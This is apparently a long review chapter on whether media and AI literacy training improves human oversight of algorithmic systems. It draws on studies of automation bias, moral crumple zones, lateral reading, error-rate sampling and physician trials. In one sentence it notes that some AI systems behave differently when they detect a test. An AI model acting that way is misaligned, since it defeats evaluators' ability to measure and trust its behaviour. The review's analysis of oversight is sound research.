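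Bulger and Davison (2018), in *The Promises, Challenges, and Futures of Media Literacy*, reviewed the evidence for Data & Society, the research institute that boyd founded. They found that courses generally help people recognise bias and think about how others make messages, and that longer courses help more. They also found signs of overconfidence. In one survey of 11- to 18-year-olds, those who had discussed credibility with parents or teachers were more likely to believe a hoax website, although adults may have talked more to the children who needed it.

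Bulger and Davison's most useful point for oversight is that users can't examine what companies such as Facebook and Google leave out when they select items for each user. Someone can therefore judge an article carefully without being able to judge the selection. Bulger and Davison conclude that institutions, technology companies and governments share the responsibility for reliable information. Most of their recommendations are about improving media literacy, but they think nobody should treat it as a cure for everything.

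### Policies that depend on a human overseer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) applies this argument to AI most fully. It examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Another 14 stress that staff must be free to use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

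Green thinks that none of this offers much protection. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research Green cites suggests that they don't. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges often made the opposite mistake and overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, though their own judgement was often worse than the algorithm's. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

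Better information doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In several studies, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green also argues that organisations create a basic mismatch when they adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

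However, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of an algorithm's errors. Green calls it an open question how far oversight could improve, and mentions promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The survey also defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The findings therefore count against relying on people to catch single errors as they occur. They are much weaker evidence against oversight by someone who has a week to study a large sample of a system's past decisions.

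Green also objects that requiring oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as its score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it can, the court still had to ask whether the score was accurate and fair enough to use, which it couldn't establish by pointing to the judge's discretion.

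Green would make institutions justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first write a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision, how accurate and fair it is, and what evidence there is that people can oversee it. To get this evidence, developers would test the algorithm with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor its staff's use of the algorithm afterwards. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has decided since 2018 whether city departments may use surveillance technology. Green would have everyone assume that human oversight won't work until an agency shows otherwise. Green would also ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they were.

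The logistics company does not need a city council's approval, but it could run the same test. Before buying the screening system, it could have several recruiters review a set of old applications at their normal pace, including some that the system had judged wrongly. The company would learn more about its oversight from this test than from any certificate they held. If the recruiters missed most of the errors, the company would have to change the job or do without the system.

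### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that when such a system fails, the nearest human overseer can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen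 not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control back to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

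This case partly supports those who favour training. Every pilot learns to lower the nose to recover from a stall, and Elish accepts that the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to do so. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, which gave them less chance to practise flying by hand.

Green describes a similar case involving AI. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

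Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. On this reasoning the recruiter may be less likely to be blamed than a pilot, because wrongful rejections also come to light slowly, if at all. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea about public blame, so they can't show how common crumple zones are or who would be liable in court.

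A company could use literacy training to shift blame to its staff. If a rejected applicant complains, the company could argue that it had trained the recruiter, as Article 4 of the AI Act encourages, so the recruiter should have noticed the problem. Green argues that leaders shouldn't blame staff for failing at a task that nobody had shown they were able to do, though staff would keep some responsibility for what they could reasonably have done.

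### What the recruiter can't get from a course

Time is the simplest example. If the recruiter knows about the system's problem with career breaks, they know which rejected applications to read first. But reading the 200 from people who had taken a long break would take ten hours, and the recruiter has one day for the whole vacancy.

The recruiter also has no authority to change the threshold or suspend the system, so however well they understand the problem, they have to persuade someone else to act.

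Overruling the system carries a personal risk too. If the recruiter invites someone the system rejected and that person does the job badly, the decision is on record as the recruiter's. If the recruiter leaves a wrongful rejection alone, probably nobody will find out. A well-informed recruiter who wants to keep their job may therefore agree with the system more often than they think is right. Some agencies require staff to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, which Green thinks is worth studying. This might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing.

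Finally, someone else controls the data on errors. The vendor may have results from many customers, which the recruiter can request but not demand. The company could learn more by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants for each vacancy, if a manager approved the cost. Without such data, the recruiter sees only that the recommended applicants look good, so the system seems to be working. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a similar position when they judged the water level in the reactor core, which they couldn't see, from the level in another tank.

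### Who still has to know something

People who favour literacy can reply that institutions consist of people. Someone at the company has to design the trial and interpret the results, and whoever reviews the plan has to understand it well enough to turn down a bad one. Green's proposal is an improvement because it moves much of the need for knowledge from the recruiter, who has three minutes per application, to people who have weeks and can hire experts. But a manager who doesn't know the difference between accuracy and the rate of wrongful rejections will see the vendor's figure of 93.5 per cent and approve the purchase.

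Public review also depends on people being able to take part, and Ofcom's early years suggest that this is difficult. Livingstone and Lunt found that the more openly Ofcom consulted, the more campaign groups struggled to respond, because they lacked the money, time and expertise. The researchers also held 16 focus groups with 114 people in 2006. Participants complained about pointless rules and, later in the same discussions, about a lack of protection from banks and contracts, but few had done anything about either complaint. Green admits that getting people to participate in decisions about algorithms remains an unsolved problem.

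The applicants need some knowledge as well. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey would let people ask for a human to review a solely automated decision. Green objects that this leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask. That is a fair criticism of relying on the right to a review, but also a reason to teach people about it. An applicant who doesn't know that software scored their CV won't question the score. Media and information literacy already teaches people to ask who made a decision, how, and what they left out.

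Still, the pattern with career breaks would appear only if many applicants complained to the same place, such as a regulator or a trade union, and someone there compared their cases.

### What would count against each side

If a course made overseers much better at catching wrong outputs without making them reject more correct ones, that would be strong evidence against the institutional view, provided their hours, powers and access to data stayed the same. It would also weaken the view if organisations that went through a review like Green's kept adopting equally faulty systems because writing the report had become a formality.

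The literacy view would be hard to defend if overseers did better with more time, more authority and better data, and taking a course brought no further improvement. Evidence that training mostly made overseers more confident rather than better at oversight would also count against it.

A large employer could test the two views together. It could choose half of its recruiters at random to take a course, and give half of each group more time and a record of the system's past errors. All the recruiters would then check the same set of past applications. If the course helped only those who also had the extra time and the record, the employer would waste money by paying for the course without providing both.

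## Whether skill at judging sources carries over to judging systems

An employer deciding whether to pay for a course can learn something from existing trials of media-literacy teaching, nearly all of which concern websites and news stories. Michael Rowe and others who want to extend literacy to AI expect people who have learnt to judge sources to have a head start in judging AI. Whether they are right depends on how well people can learn the skill and how closely judging an AI system resembles judging a source.

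### What lessons in lateral reading achieve

Lateral reading began as a description of what experts do. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, two American education researchers, compared how professional fact checkers, historians and undergraduates judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often went wrong because they relied on features of the page itself, such as a professional design. The fact checkers read laterally, which means they opened new tabs to look for information about who ran the site.

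In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested whether schoolteachers could teach lateral reading. In one urban school district, 271 students had six lessons of about an hour over three months, while 228 others took the usual government course. One lesson plan, from the paper's supplement, begins with the website of the Against Malaria Foundation. Its plain design, .com address and requests for money may make students suspicious, but a search shows that it is a well-respected charity. Students then look at a health claim posted by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and find by searching that American regulators had warned him several times about illegal claims for his products.

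The trained students improved significantly more than the others. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that they doubled their test scores after the lessons but still earned only half of the possible points.

The test closely resembled the lessons. In one of its six tasks, students judged a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies before the course, and another such website after it. Distrusting every source would have helped students on four of the tasks, where the source had a conflict of interest or no known author. It would not have helped on the other two, where students had to choose the more trustworthy of two sources.

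*Measuring what matters* examines 109 students' answers about a climate website of the same kind, before and after a biology teacher taught them five such lessons. Before the lessons, 7 per cent of the answers showed an attempt to read laterally, and afterwards 61 per cent did. There was no comparison group, but the change is too large to come from practice alone. Some students, however, left the page and found the decisive fact, that Exxon Mobil had funded the organisation, but misread it. They concluded that the organisation must be credible because such a large company supported it.

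Adults seem to gain less from shorter teaching. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomised trial of 2,666 German adults, a nationally representative sample. Some learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, but some of the improvements were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, every group in the trial had improved, so practice with the test may explain part of the gain.

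### Whether the lessons teach discernment or suspicion

Lateral reading is only one kind of media-literacy teaching. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) combines 49 experiments with a total of 81,155 participants. It reports results as Cohen's d (a different quantity from d′), which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Teaching reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 and improved discernment by 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.76 means the average trained person does better than about 78 per cent of untrained people.

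That is a large effect for teaching, but an employer would probably see a smaller one. Courses with several sessions worked better than single sessions, and college students gained more than adults recruited online. Researchers may also leave disappointing trials unpublished, as *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests may happen with health-literacy teaching.

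In 2017 Facebook ran what was probably the largest media-literacy campaign so far, showing users in 14 countries tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess and colleagues (2020) showed the tips to a randomly chosen part of a representative American sample. The tips lowered belief in false headlines by about 0.20 points on a four-point scale, and belief in mainstream headlines by about 0.05. Discernment, the gap between the two, rose by about 0.15 points, or 26.5 per cent. The share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 per cent. After about three weeks, a third of the improvement in discernment remained.

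In India, the tips improved discernment by 17.5 per cent in a highly educated online sample, but the improvement had disappeared by the second survey. The tips had no measurable effect in a largely rural area in the north, where researchers interviewed people face to face.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested two sets of tips, along with fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most of the interventions made Americans and Poles doubt true statements more. But tips on spotting fake news, much like Facebook's, slightly reduced Americans' belief in false statements without significantly increasing their doubt about true ones.

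Hoes and colleagues hoped to improve on these tips by telling people how to recognise bias in the news. The new tips increased doubt about true statements in Poland and, by a borderline margin, in the United States, but did not significantly reduce belief in false ones in either country. Neither set of tips improved discernment anywhere, and all the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later. Critical scholars recommend something close to looking for bias, so this result should worry them a little, although the participants saw only two mock Facebook posts, which is far less than a critical education would involve.

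Results from other trials also conflict. *Brief and Effective* (Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol, 2026) found that tips improved discernment in a representative Slovak sample. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues) reanalysed 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, on "inoculation", which teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. It found that games and videos improved discernment without making participants more inclined to reject news in general. Teaching can therefore improve discernment without adding suspicion, but a particular course may not.

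Most people may not need to be more suspicious of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which covers 194,438 people in 40 countries, reports that they rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They were slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones.

Many of these experiments have people rate headlines or screenshots. *Measuring what matters* criticises such tests because people can't leave a screenshot to investigate its source, so they can't use lateral reading even if they are good at it. The tests may therefore miss some of what longer courses teach.

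### When looking things up makes people more credulous

Searching online doesn't always help people judge whether news is true. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged real news articles. Their answers were compared with the most common verdict of six professional fact checkers. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent.

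In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to false. The effect was about as large for articles published three to six months earlier and for articles about Covid-19.

A browser extension in the fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall. The increase appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Results varied with the search terms. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63 per cent of the time, while searches for "famine" without it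 returned none. More generally, 77 per cent of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. People with lower digital literacy copied headlines and addresses more often.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. It made people more likely to believe articles whether they were true or false, much as some tips make people more sceptical of all articles.

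Aslett and colleagues hadn't taught their participants to search well. Wineburg's students learned to read through the results before clicking and to ask who ran each site, and the same training might have protected Aslett's participants. Aslett's experiments are evidence against telling people to "look it up" without teaching them how, which is roughly what a short AI course does when it tells staff to verify every output.

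### What changes when an AI system produces the answer

Lateral readers ask who is behind a piece of information, which helps because different people run different websites and some have earned more trust than others. A chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same company, so investigating the company doesn't show which answers are right. Similarly, what the recruiter learns about the screening system's vendor might justify more or less trust in all 1,000 decisions, but it gives no reason to trust one rejection more than another.

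AI answers are also less stable than published sources. Thousands of people may read the same dubious article, and some of them will write about what is wrong with it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow, or for someone who words it differently, so a user may get an answer that no one else has checked.

Skill at judging sources can help people check the claims inside an AI system's answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Looking up any one of the six would have exposed the problem. Media teachers are right that the skill carries over almost unchanged to this kind of error.

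Lateral reading also prepares people for well-written mistakes. Careless writing used to be a rough sign of a careless source, but language models produce false statements in the same confident, well-organised prose as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users confuse good writing with reliability. Someone who has learned to disregard a website's design should accept that an answer's style proves little. But fact checkers can rely on a source's reputation instead of its appearance. Readers of AI output need a substitute for reputation too, and the obvious one is a record of how often the system is wrong on similar cases.

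### What people infer from a few answers

Without such a record, people tend to generalise from the answers they have seen. This usually works with humans, since someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do simple arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested how well it works with language models.

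Participants in the survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, people mostly kept their original estimates. The changes they did make were fairly consistent, and they changed their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

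People sometimes badly misjudged what a model could do. When they saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, an open model from Meta, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of who was playing where in one puzzle about a football team, then failed on another with almost the same wording.

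Vafa and colleagues next built a statistical model of how people revise their estimates and used it to score eight language models. The score, from 0 to 1, was higher when people's confidence matched what the model could do, and it penalised misplaced confidence more heavily as the stakes rose. For people willing to use a model they thought more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest, at 0.569. For people who wanted to be 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. The differences at 99 per cent were tiny, but GPT-4's greater ability no longer gave it an advantage.

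A better model can produce worse results. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. People give A only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. They reasonably assume that B can do all three kinds, so they give it equal numbers of each, and it gets a third of them wrong.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 and Llama-2 date from 2023 and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. It is unclear whether people have become better at predicting the remaining mistakes. They have had more practice with chatbots, but fewer chances to learn where mistakes occur because mistakes are rarer. The study was also limited because each judgement followed a single answer and the final comparison used predicted human estimates.

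The problem doesn't depend on the model's age. If the screening system correctly rejects ten applicants who have never supervised anyone, the recruiter may conclude that the system understands the job. But the recruiter has learned almost nothing about how it treats a good supervisor who spent a year caring for a parent.

### From correct outputs to an error rate

A better method is to draw outputs at random, check them and count the errors. If a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample contains no errors, statisticians usually rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any error rate that would produce such a sample less than 5 per cent of the time.

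Suppose the recruiter checks 100 random outputs and finds no errors. If the error rate were 3 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5 per cent, so the recruiter can rule out a rate of 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not a rate much lower. The system could still be making almost 30 errors in every 1,000 decisions. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked, and it works well for samples of about 30 or more.

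| Outputs checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still possible (95% confidence) | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |

The recruiter would have to read full-time for about a month, without finding a mistake, to confirm that a system making millions of decisions errs no more than once in a thousand.

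The first row matters most for fairness. If only 5 of the 100 outputs concern applicants who trained abroad, the recruiter can't rule out an error rate of up to 45 per cent for them, even though the overall bound is 3 per cent. Checking 100 decisions about that group would take another five hours, but somebody has to think of the group first, and the critical habit of asking who loses helps with that too.

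These bounds are optimistic. A single error among the 100 raises the bound from 3 to about 4.7 per cent. If the recruiter notices only 70 per cent of errors, the bound is 4.2 per cent even when they find none. The sample also has to be random, which rules out the vendor's demonstration, and the result applies only to the version of the system and the kind of applicants sampled.

Lateral reading doesn't teach people to judge error rates. Readers learn to trust a source that has often been right, which is sensible, but they seldom have to ask how many correct stories would be enough to justify that trust. Wineburg's students judged whether sources were trustworthy but never had to estimate how often one was wrong, so their improvement isn't evidence that they would be better at judging an error rate.

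### Reading laterally about the system itself

A stronger argument for transfer is that the recruiter could treat the screening system like the unfamiliar website, leaving the vendor's page to find out what others have discovered. There may be independent evaluations, reports of incidents at other companies, or a system card, in which a developer describes how it tested a system and what faults it found. One person can't check 3,000 outputs in a working day, but a laboratory or a regulator may already have checked that many.

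The questions from the lateral reading lessons suit this task well. The recruiter should ask who carried out an evaluation, who paid for it, and what they stood to gain from a good result. Developers write their own system cards, so praise in a card deserves about as much trust as the climate website's description of itself. A developer's admission of a fault is more credible because it goes against the developer's interest.

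The recruiter would also need to choose search terms carefully. Copying a phrase from the vendor's brochure will probably bring up pages that repeat the brochure, much as copying a false headline brought up more false stories. Searching for the type of system together with "audit" or "lawsuit" should work better. If nothing turns up, that may only mean that nobody has examined this type of system.

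Understanding the information that does turn up is harder. Incident reports, for example, show how a system can fail but not how often. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and used three language models to identify those in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. The yearly number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, but their share of all incidents did not rise comparably. A reader can't tell from the rising number alone whether people became more careless. They would need to divide it by the number of times people used AI, which a list of incidents doesn't contain.

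Evaluations report rates, but some rates depend heavily on which cases the evaluator chose. The screening system recommended 80 of the original 125 suitable applicants and 20 of the 875 unsuitable ones, so 80 per cent of the people it recommended were suitable. If a laboratory tests the same system on 500 suitable and 500 unsuitable applicants, and the system recommends the same share of each group as before, it will recommend about 320 suitable applicants and 11 unsuitable ones. The laboratory can truthfully report that 97 per cent of the recommended applicants were suitable, and also that the system's accuracy was 81 per cent, well below the vendor's 93.5 per cent.

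Asking who paid for the test won't explain the difference, because nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything. The recruiter has to know that both figures change with the proportion of suitable applicants in the pile. The system recommends 64 per cent of the suitable applicants in both cases.

Several other points could mislead a careful reader who knew no statistics. An evaluator who compares 20 groups of applicants at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about one to look unfairly treated by chance, even if the system is fair. A vendor's claim of "25 per cent fewer errors" could mean a fall from 40 errors to 30 in every hundred decisions, or from 4 to 3. The 26.5 per cent improvement from Facebook's tips is likewise a relative figure, about a quarter of a gap of only about half a point. A result also may not hold outside the test, since some AI systems behave differently when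 they detect a test.

To interpret an evaluation, the recruiter needs to understand denominators, random samples, margins of error and how a percentage depends on the mix of cases. Most introductory statistics courses cover these, and a literacy course could include them without much difficulty. A recruiter trained in both literacy and statistics could find an evaluation the vendor never mentioned, check who paid for it, and notice that it included only 12 applicants with long career breaks. They would also know that 12 correct decisions out of 12 are compatible with a true error rate of 22 per cent.

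## Whether teaching AI literacy helps people catch AI errors

Researchers can test the value of AI literacy courses directly instead of inferring it from lessons about websites. They can give people advice from an AI system, make sure some of it is wrong, and see whether those who took a course reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Few trials include all of these steps.

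Many evaluations ask people to rate their own AI skills, which is easier than measuring whether they catch AI errors. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students rated their own AI literacy at 3.57 on average before a course and 4.23 after it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training. They then rated themselves higher than a control group did on several skills, including programming AI, but not significantly higher on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them.

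Other trials measure behaviour or intentions, but not whether people catch errors. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, found that Australians who watched a short animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT about risky health problems than those who saw a set of images. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that people read before a chatbot tried to change their views. Someone who became warier of all AI would do well on either measure, even if they were no better at catching errors.

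### Reading about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each student got eight maths puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger, each with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The wrong answers were real GPT-4o mistakes, and the researchers picked ones that looked trustworthy at first. Students decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

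Beforehand, 19 of the students, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The text included a warning that ChatGPT can get simple maths and logic wrong and sounds confident when it does. These students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the text. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for.

Overall, students adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers. Those who had read the full text adopted 48.7 per cent and the others 55.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. But readers of the full text also rejected 36.8 per cent of the right answers, compared with 19.1 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

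If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, the signal-detection measure d′, which reflects how well students told wrong answers from right ones, was about 0.73 for those who read only the introduction and 0.37 for those who read everything. The criterion, which reflects how reluctant they were to reject an answer, was 0.51 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. These are rough figures calculated from group averages, but they suggest that the text made students more willing to reject answers without making them better at recognizing which ones were wrong.

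Some of the mistakes were not subtle. In one answer, ChatGPT worked out that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its conclusion. Students who did reject a wrong answer seldom found the right one. They managed it in 22 of 69 cases, which is not much better than guessing among four options. (The recruiter has it easier, because someone who disagrees with "reject" has only one other answer to choose.)

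Taking longer didn't clearly help either. Students who spent more time on an answer were less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

The text advised students to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, to ask for its reasoning, and to check facts elsewhere. The students had only a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. The trial therefore tested whether knowing about ChatGPT helps people judge a finished answer, not whether the advice works.

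Earlier studies of other AI systems were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 study by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin in which warning people that a model would do worse on cases unlike its training data reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin later tested literacy teaching more broadly in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022). According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), their participants learned to rely on models that performed well and to hold back when the outputs were uncertain or flawed.

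Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. The content of the warnings may also matter. In their 2021 study, Chiang and Yin told people which cases to worry about. The Estonian students learned, correctly, that ChatGPT's mistakes can appear anywhere, which gave them no reason to doubt one puzzle more than another.

### Practising with a chatbot

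*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a workshop in which pupils practised. The study included 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. Two days before the test, 76 attended the two-hour workshop and the other 40 did not.

The workshop began with an explanation of how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked for more. None of the exercises resembled the science problems in the test.

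In the test, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils weren't told that three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, which made a generic or incomplete answer likely.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the underspecified prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They accepted almost as many good prompts as the control group (74.4 and 79.2 per cent, not a reliable difference), so they showed little of the general suspicion that the Estonian text produced.

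It is less certain that the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from bad ones. Their d′ was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group, but chance could explain the difference. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. In the control group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own did worse than when they accepted it, whereas workshop pupils could reword a prompt without losing marks. The two groups' final marks differed only slightly, at 11.4 and 10.3 out of 20.

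The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so one group may already have been better at science. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

The answers were also bad because the prompts were incomplete. A pupil could discover this by comparing the prompt with the problem on paper. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether pupils could check facts against outside sources. A recruiter who can spot incomplete prompts might notice that the job description in the screening system leaves out night shifts. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't help when the system had complete information and still misjudged an applicant.

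### Physicians with twenty hours of training

Two trials in Pakistan involved professionals, with much more training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians learned about AI and then diagnosed up to six fictitious patients in 75 minutes. All could consult their usual resources, and half could also consult GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 per cent and the others 42.6 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points.

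GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But the physicians did better than GPT-4o in 31 per cent of cases, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose staff led the trial. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the physicians could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations for six patients. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Consulting the recommendations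 was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The difference is 11.6 points raw and 14.0 points adjusted (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These figures are averages over all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients whose recommendations were the same in both groups, the raw loss on the other three was about 23 points.

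Twenty hours of training therefore did not remove automation bias. The trial can't show whether training reduced it, because the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) included no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost 15 points, or 40. The earlier trial has the same limitation, because Akhtar's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), specified training for every participant. That trial's abstract nevertheless says that the results underscore a "critical need for AI education". The results may be good evidence for giving trained physicians a chatbot, but they don't show what the training contributed.

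The second trial also does not show that physicians would do better without the chatbot, because it compared flawed recommendations with unaltered ones rather than with no recommendations.

In the first trial, the physicians did worse than the chatbot they consulted, presumably because they passed up some of its good advice. Some of the gap may just reflect differences in thoroughness, since the scoring gives points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. In the second trial, the physicians followed bad advice. A course that made them more suspicious might have helped in the second trial and hurt in the first.

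### Warnings and signals with the advice

A physician may have taken the course months before seeing the patient, so some researchers have tried putting a warning next to the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 Americans to answer two hard questions from the law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the law-school questions was wrong half the time.

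A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the advice with a standing reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. All three interventions tended to reduce over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on good advice as well. Only the reminder improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and it did so on the law-school questions but not on the beans.

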